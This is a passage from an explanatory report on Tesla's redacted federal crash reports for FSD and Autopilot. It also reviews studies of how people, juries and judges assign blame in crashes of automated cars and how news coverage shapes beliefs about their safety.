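Some of the growth may have other causes. According to Motorhead, the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36 percent in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 percent in its October 2026 report, and city streets have more crashes per mile. Tesla may also be reporting crashes more thoroughly since NHTSA began auditing its crash reports. The increase is too large to ignore, but it does not show that the software got worse.

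A better test would divide FSD's crashes by FSD's miles, but Tesla prevents outsiders from doing that. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Tesla withholds all three. Without the software version, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can reliably separate FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes.

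Electrek found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its Level 2 reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs. NHTSA tells companies to keep confidentiality requests narrow and to mark the specific words they consider confidential. It seems unlikely that nearly every narrative consists entirely of trade secrets, especially when competitors publish theirs. But NHTSA withholds the text until its chief counsel rules on the request, and says federal law requires it to do so.

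Electrek also found that Tesla had filed about 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000. This does not mean Tesla's cars cause 85 percent of such crashes. Electrek believes that people drive more miles with Tesla's systems than with any other company's. Tesla also receives far more data from its cars than most competitors do. NHTSA warns that a company with little telemetry may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it and mentions that the system was on. Some of the gap in reports between Tesla and other carmakers therefore exists because Tesla learns of a larger share of its crashes.

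July 2026 was a record month, with 236 reported Tesla crashes, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). The public had not linked any of those four to driver assistance. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*) reported three more fatal crashes, identified by tracing redacted records.

One of Electrek's earlier cases shows why the missing fields matter. A 2019 Tesla Model 3 drove past a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, on the evening of 6 July 2025 and collided with a left-turning Honda Civic. The crash killed the Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, and sent all four people in the Tesla to hospital. Local reports treated it as an ordinary failure to stop by a driver. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla had marked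 driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

This shows that a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, but not why the car failed to stop. If the system was FSD, which is supposed to obey stop signs, the software may have missed one. If it was basic Autopilot, which controls only steering and speed, the driver should have known to brake. The driver may also have overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, as in Katy and Key Largo. The software version and the narrative could probably rule out some of these explanations, but Tesla blacked out both. Tesla told NHTSA that it has the car's event recorder data and telemetry, so investigators can still find out.

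Some crashes of Tesla's robotaxis involve a remote operator. Tesla classified one of four crashes it reported in mid-2026 as a remote operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Motorhead says the latest reports include five interventions by remote operators. Such a crash belongs in the automated count if the ADS was on within 30 seconds of it, even if an employee was steering from an office. This is a takeover like any other, so a fair analysis would group these crashes with the three takeovers in the example above. It would also examine why the car needed help and whether the employee could see enough to drive it safely.

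Electrek's tracing works mainly for fatal crashes, because it depends on matching Tesla's report to a news story. Nonfatal injury crashes get much less coverage, so for most of Tesla's reports the public still can't find out whether the software made a mistake, the driver overrode it, or another car rear-ended a stopped Tesla.

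## Whom do people blame, and what do they conclude about safety?

Few people read federal crash reports, so most judge a crash from a short news story. Psychologists recreate this by asking volunteers to read a short description of an invented crash and say who is to blame. When a human and a car share the driving and both make mistakes, people tend to blame the human more. But they usually blame a car that drives itself more than they would blame a human driver for the same crash.

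### When a driver and a car both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments about crashes that kill pedestrians, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In most versions, the car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who monitored the first and could intervene. Either could be a person or the car's software. Software that drives while a person monitors it resembles Autopilot, and software that monitors a human driver resembles a safety system that takes over in an emergency.

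In a "missed intervention", the primary driver stays on a course that will kill a pedestrian and the secondary driver does not swerve, so both make a mistake. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course until the secondary driver steers into the pedestrian. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

After a bad intervention, people blamed whoever had made the mistake. In the first experiment, participants rated that driver about 64 points higher than the other, with no reliable difference between a person and software. After a missed intervention, they rated the person about 17 points higher than the software.

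Software also got less blame when it had a human partner. In the second experiment, a car that failed to swerve got a blame score of 75.6 when it drove alone, but 59.5 for the same failure when a person was monitoring it. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone predicts that a nearby person will draw blame away from the machine.

The size of the effect varied greatly between experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | Extra blame for the human when both failed |
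|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Two drivers in every car | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2. Comparison with cars that have one driver | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3. Choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4. Mock newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5. Mock newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The last experiment is the best guide to what Americans in general think, and it found the smallest difference, 2.6 points (95 percent confidence interval about 1 to 4). The fourth experiment used the same format but found a difference of 10.7 points, probably because the participants were different.

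Awad and colleagues worry that the public will react too weakly to faults in cars that share the driving with a person, and that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly. They would prefer federal safety standards. As a precedent, they say carmakers largely escaped liability for occupants' injuries before the 1960s because people blamed the driver for the crash. They say it took regulation to make companies design cars that protect people in a collision.

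A difference of 2.6 points is weak support for this prediction about juries. A participant could also give both drivers 100, so the ratings are not shares of fault. In the representative sample, the software averaged about 66 and the person about 68. The *Benavides* jury had to divide 100 percent of the fault between Tesla and McGee. It gave McGee twice as much as Tesla after hearing evidence about his dropped phone and his speed, which probably mattered more than any general tendency to blame people.

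### A takeover request that comes too late

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied handbacks in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. Each of their 250 participants read one of five stories about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time. The car then met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over immediately, but the driver failed to, and the car crashed.

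The stories differed only in what the driver had been doing. One driver was watching the road. Two were distracted for a few seconds, one by looking for a podcast and one by wondering what to have for dinner. The other two were distracted for longer, one by reading the news and one by daydreaming about a holiday.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than an attentive driver, but they did not blame drivers significantly more for choosing a distraction than for letting their minds wander.

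Participants' answers imply that they thought distraction reduced a driver's ability to take control by about 23 points. But that perceived loss made no detectable difference to how responsible they held the driver. Within the 99 percent confidence interval, a loss that large would reduce the driver's responsibility by at most about 5 points.

It is reasonable to blame a driver who decides to read the news, because that driver caused their own lack of readiness. Blaming the driver who watched the road throughout is harder to justify, because that driver supervised the car properly until the takeover request. Participants still held that driver mainly responsible.

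The gap between driver and car was much larger here than in Awad and colleagues' experiments, probably because the car had requested a takeover, so readers may have thought the driver was already responsible for driving. If so, a takeover request moves blame onto the driver even when it comes too late to be useful. Under Britain's rule, by contrast, the user-in-charge normally stays immune until the transition period ends.

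Beckers and colleagues analysed 238 written comments and found that participants who mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings, including the car's design, held the manufacturer more responsible and the driver less responsible. This doesn't prove that learning about the design changes people's minds, because people who already blamed the manufacturer would be more likely to mention its design.

### When the software drives alone

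To compare software with human drivers, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues at Cardiff University asked 206 people in the UK to imagine being passengers in six incidents (*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, 2023). In one, a child runs out between parked cars and the vehicle swerves into one of the cars. Half of the participants read that an automated system was driving and half that an experienced person was. The researchers described both as having an impeccable safety record.

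In five of the six incidents, participants blamed the software more than they blamed the human driver for doing the same thing. They did so when the vehicle hit something, but not after a near miss.

The exception was a case in which pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus as the vehicle passed it. Participants blamed the human driver more in this case. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human to guess that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road, but expect a computer to react better to sudden events.

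The researchers tested this idea with another 200 people by changing the clues before each emergency. For example, a pedestrian faced towards the road or away from it, or the stopped vehicle was a bus or a lorry. Participants blamed the human driver more when the clues were strong and the software more when the clues were weak. The evidence is modest, since a pattern this strong would appear about 3 percent of the time even if the clues made no difference. But the pattern fits the bus result, and a general prejudice against machines would not explain why the blame reversed.

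People may misjudge what self-driving software can do. In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes, its software often avoided a collision by slowing down early. Someone who believes that computers cannot anticipate danger might excuse a mistake that a good system would not make. The same person might also blame software for failing to stop when the distance was too short for any brakes.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues asked how people judge an automated car that breaks a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass. Across their experiments, participants blamed the automated car more, and trusted it less, than a human driver who took the same illegal action. When the action was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was.

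Goodall thinks that automated cars were hit from behind partly because they stopped completely where human drivers roll through. If makers let their cars roll through too, the cars might be hit less often, but people would probably judge a car more harshly than a human driver if it then hurt someone.

Pöllänen and colleagues (2020), in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, asked 396 people to divide blame among five parties after a car hit a pedestrian. When the car was fully automated, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. They blamed the government more when the crash was severe.

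People still place some blame on users. Zhai found in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that people hold the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than the passengers of ordinary taxis. Participants did not think that the occupants had more control over the driving, but they expected them to foresee what might happen if they used a driverless car. People may therefore still blame a user who has legal immunity.

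### What 967 judges decided

*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) examined whether judges, who are used to setting aside irrelevant facts, treat software and people alike. The participants were 967 judges, almost all of them trial judges, at conferences in the United States and Canada. They read about a taxi, either human-driven or fully driverless, that hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled the driver's eyes or the car's sensors. The text stated that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

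In the first experiment, with 531 judges, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average, judges assigned 52 percent of the fault to the taxi when it drove itself and 43 percent when a person drove it. The difference matters because in the states concerned, a pedestrian with more than half of the fault gets no compensation. A judge who gave the average answer would award her 52 percent of her losses against the driverless taxi and nothing against the human-driven one. 67 percent of judges gave the driverless taxi at least half of the fault, compared with 51 percent for the human-driven taxi.

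Some of the judges read a version in which the human driver had a name. The name made a difference as well:

| Who was driving | Average share of fault | Judges who assigned at least half |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 47% | 60% |
| DeShawn | 43% | 49% |
| Brad | 39% | 43% |

The results for the software and for Bonnie, the female driver, did not differ significantly, so judges seem to have treated the two about equally harshly. Rachlinski and Wistrich attribute the harsh treatment of Bonnie to an old stereotype about female drivers.

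They also conclude that judges are biased against automated cars. But the first experiment may not show bias, because a judge could reasonably find more fault with the company than with a person. Glare is a familiar excuse for a person, while a company could have tested its sensors against mirrored buildings, and every car in its fleet may share the weakness.

That defence does not work for the second experiment, in which the taxi company had already accepted full liability. The judges only had to decide how much to award for the pedestrian's pain and suffering, which was identical in both versions. They awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi had driven itself and $256,000 when a person had driven it.

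This is better evidence of bias, but the effect is subtle. The median award was $100,000 in both groups, so the averages differed because of awards at the extremes. Nine judges awarded nothing against the driverless taxi, compared with 21 against the human-driven one. The overall difference was statistically significant, but more than a fifth of the 436 judges named no figure, and many of them said they needed more information.

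### Why the results differ

Awad et al. and Beckers et al. compared how much people blame the driver and the automation in the same car, while the Cardiff team and Rachlinski and Wistrich tested whether people judge a driverless car more harshly than a human-driven one. Someone can therefore, without contradiction, blame a driver more than Autopilot for one crash and a robotaxi more than a taxi driver for another.

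| Situation | Whom people blamed more | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person and software share the driving and both fail | The person | Awad and colleagues; Beckers and colleagues |
| They share the driving and one makes the mistake | Whoever made it | Awad and colleagues |
| Software drives alone and the danger appears suddenly | The software, compared with a human driver | Zhang and colleagues |
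| Software drives alone and there were clear clues to the danger | A human driver, compared with the software | Zhang and colleagues |
| Software drives alone and glare fools its sensors | The software, compared with a human driver | Rachlinski and Wistrich |

Research by Peng Liu and Yong Du, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, does not fit this pattern well. They studied cars that share the driving with a person and found that people blamed the automation and its maker more than the driver. Awad and colleagues, by contrast, had found no reliable difference when only one of the two made a mistake.

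The wording may explain this. Zhang and colleagues point out that Liu and Du's participants read about a "malfunction" when the automation caused the crash and about inattentiveness when the driver did. A malfunction sounds like a broken product, whereas everyone's attention lapses sometimes. News reports and court filings use the same words, so the one a lawyer or journalist chooses may affect whom people blame.

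All of these studies used invented crashes. Participants read a few sentences that stated the facts as certain, but after a real crash the two sides often dispute the facts. Real jurors also see photographs, hear from experts and argue with each other before they decide. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which facts affect blame than of how a particular trial will end.

### When the automated car did nothing wrong

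People can lose trust in an automated car even when someone else plainly caused the crash. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe an experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which another car caused a collision in a realistic driving simulator. Participants who had been driving themselves blamed the other car, while those who had been using an automated system blamed the system.

They also describe a study by Liu, Du and Xu, whose participants read about crashes of self-driving and human-driven cars. The participants found the self-driving car's crashes more serious and less acceptable. They also thought the automation deserved more responsibility, even when a third party had caused the crash.

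High expectations could explain this result. Someone who believes that a computer sees everything and reacts instantly may think the car should have got out of the way. Waymo's simulations of crashes started by other drivers suggest that this is sometimes true, but it makes little sense to expect it of a car waiting at a red light with traffic on both sides.

News coverage can encourage the same conclusion. Bloomberg's *Humans are slamming into driverless cars and exposing a key flaw* (December 2015) reported that self-driving cars had twice the crash rate of human drivers and were achieving "the exact opposite" of a world without accidents. It also explained that inattentive or aggressive humans usually hit the cars from behind at low speed.

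The doubled rate matches the one that Schoettle and Sivak calculated from only 11 crashes of automated cars. So few minor crashes could not show that the cars were making roads more dangerous. It was still reasonable to ask whether the cars' cautious driving surprised people behind them, and Goodall later found some evidence that it did.

### How coverage of the Katy crash changed

The account of the Katy crash quickly shifted from blaming the software to clearing it. On the night of the crash, ABC13 Houston's *Woman killed, driver injured after Tesla crashes through Katy-area home, HCSO says* (2026) reported that the driver had told investigators the car was on Autopilot. The station's online summary of the story attributed this claim to the investigators themselves, so people who read only the summary would have taken the driver's account for an official finding.

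Other outlets differed on whether to report as fact that the Tesla was in Autopilot. Hemingway and Pereira wrote "allegedly" in their headline the next day. Three days after the crash, the technology site Engadget stated it as fact in *Tesla in autopilot crashed into Texas home, killing one* (Chen, 2026).

After the NTSB released its preliminary report in mid-July, the same outlets put the driver's action first, as in the headlines of ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) and ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) also noted that NHTSA was still investigating.

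These later stories were much more accurate, but some went beyond the evidence. In a Pakistani newspaper's version of Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026), the subheading fairly stated that the preliminary findings supported Tesla's argument. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) had a cautious headline. But the summary on Scripps News' version stated that, according to federal investigators, the driver "is to blame", although the NTSB does not assign blame.

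Awad and colleagues' experiments suggest that this change could affect whom readers blamed. Readers in June would have pictured software driving a car into a house, while readers in July would have pictured a driver overriding a car that was about to turn safely. The July version is close to a bad intervention, and participants put nearly all of the blame for bad interventions on whoever intervened. People who read only the June stories could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the crash from people who read only the July stories. It is not known how many people saw both.

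The July stories could also mislead readers about Tesla's design. The driver's override makes it much less likely that FSD made the car speed towards the house. But Tesla could still have monitored the driver poorly and given inadequate warnings, as the family claims. NHTSA's findings on accidental steering overrides showed that a driver can override a system whose design is also at fault.

### Do these crashes distort what people believe about safety?

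Surveys show widespread unease about automated cars, but the answers vary widely with the question. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, in which about 70 percent of more than 2,000 British adults said they would be uncomfortable in an automated car travelling at 70 mph with no human control. They also cite a 2020 study of 41,932 people in 51 countries, in which 44 percent thought automated cars were somewhat or very safe. In a 2018 study that Rachlinski and Wistrich cite, 58 percent of respondents had a positive general opinion of the technology and 12 percent had a negative one.

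These surveys are a poor guide to opinion in late 2026, because Waymo's cars have driven most of their driverless miles since the surveys were done. They also cannot show whether people are mistaken about how safe the cars are, because someone may know that a robotaxi crashes less often than a human driver and still dislike riding in one. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how often automated and human-driven cars crash and compare the answers with the real rates.

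The usual argument is that news coverage distorts these beliefs by making crashes easy to remember. Zhang and colleagues explain that people tend to think an event is likely if they can easily remember an example. Journalists report many crashes of automated cars that they would ignore if a person had been driving. They can't report the crashes that the cars avoid, although Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided more than four times as many airbag crashes as they have had.

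This is plausible, and psychologists have studied the effect of memorable examples for decades. But for automated cars it remains an inference unless researchers measure people's beliefs before and after they read such news. An experiment could randomly assign people to read about a rear-ended robotaxi, with or without an explanation of who was at fault, and then ask them to estimate the crash rate.

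The Cardiff team's experiments are the closest evidence of how a single incident affects opinion of the technology as a whole. In the 2026 study, reading about an automated car that used its discretion could make people more or less accepting of automated cars in general, depending on how the incident turned out. The incidents were invented, though, and the results do not show how long such an effect would last outside an experiment.

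The 2023 study measured trust in the particular car after each incident. Participants trusted the automated car less than the human driver, but part of this gap may have existed before they read anything. People who already trusted the technology tended to trust the car afterwards, with correlations of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human drivers.

People therefore seem to judge a human driver as an individual but an automated car largely as an example of its kind. If they also judge all automated cars by what one does, one company's crash could damage trust in all the others. Cruise's crash in San Francisco, for example, might have reduced trust in Waymo. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

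News can also make a system look better than it is. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* compares the causes given in Chinese media reports from January 2015 to August 2025:

| Cause given in the report | Cars with low-level automation | Other motor vehicles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distracted driving | 28.7% | 9.8% |
| Speeding | 24.0% | 13.1% |
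| Fatigued driving | 18.5% | 12.1% |

Distraction appeared about three times as often in reports about the cars with automation as in reports about those without it. Drivers may be more distracted in these cars, as NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot suggests. Police, companies and journalists may also look harder for a distracted driver when a car has driver assistance. Media reports cannot show how much each explanation contributes, or what readers concluded.

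Readers who see many reports about distracted drivers could easily conclude that the technology is fine and only its users are careless. Beckers and colleagues' participants blamed even an attentive driver, so they would probably reach that conclusion readily. Reporters could reduce this risk by adding how the car checked for attention and how long the driver had to respond, but whether this would change readers' minds is still untested.
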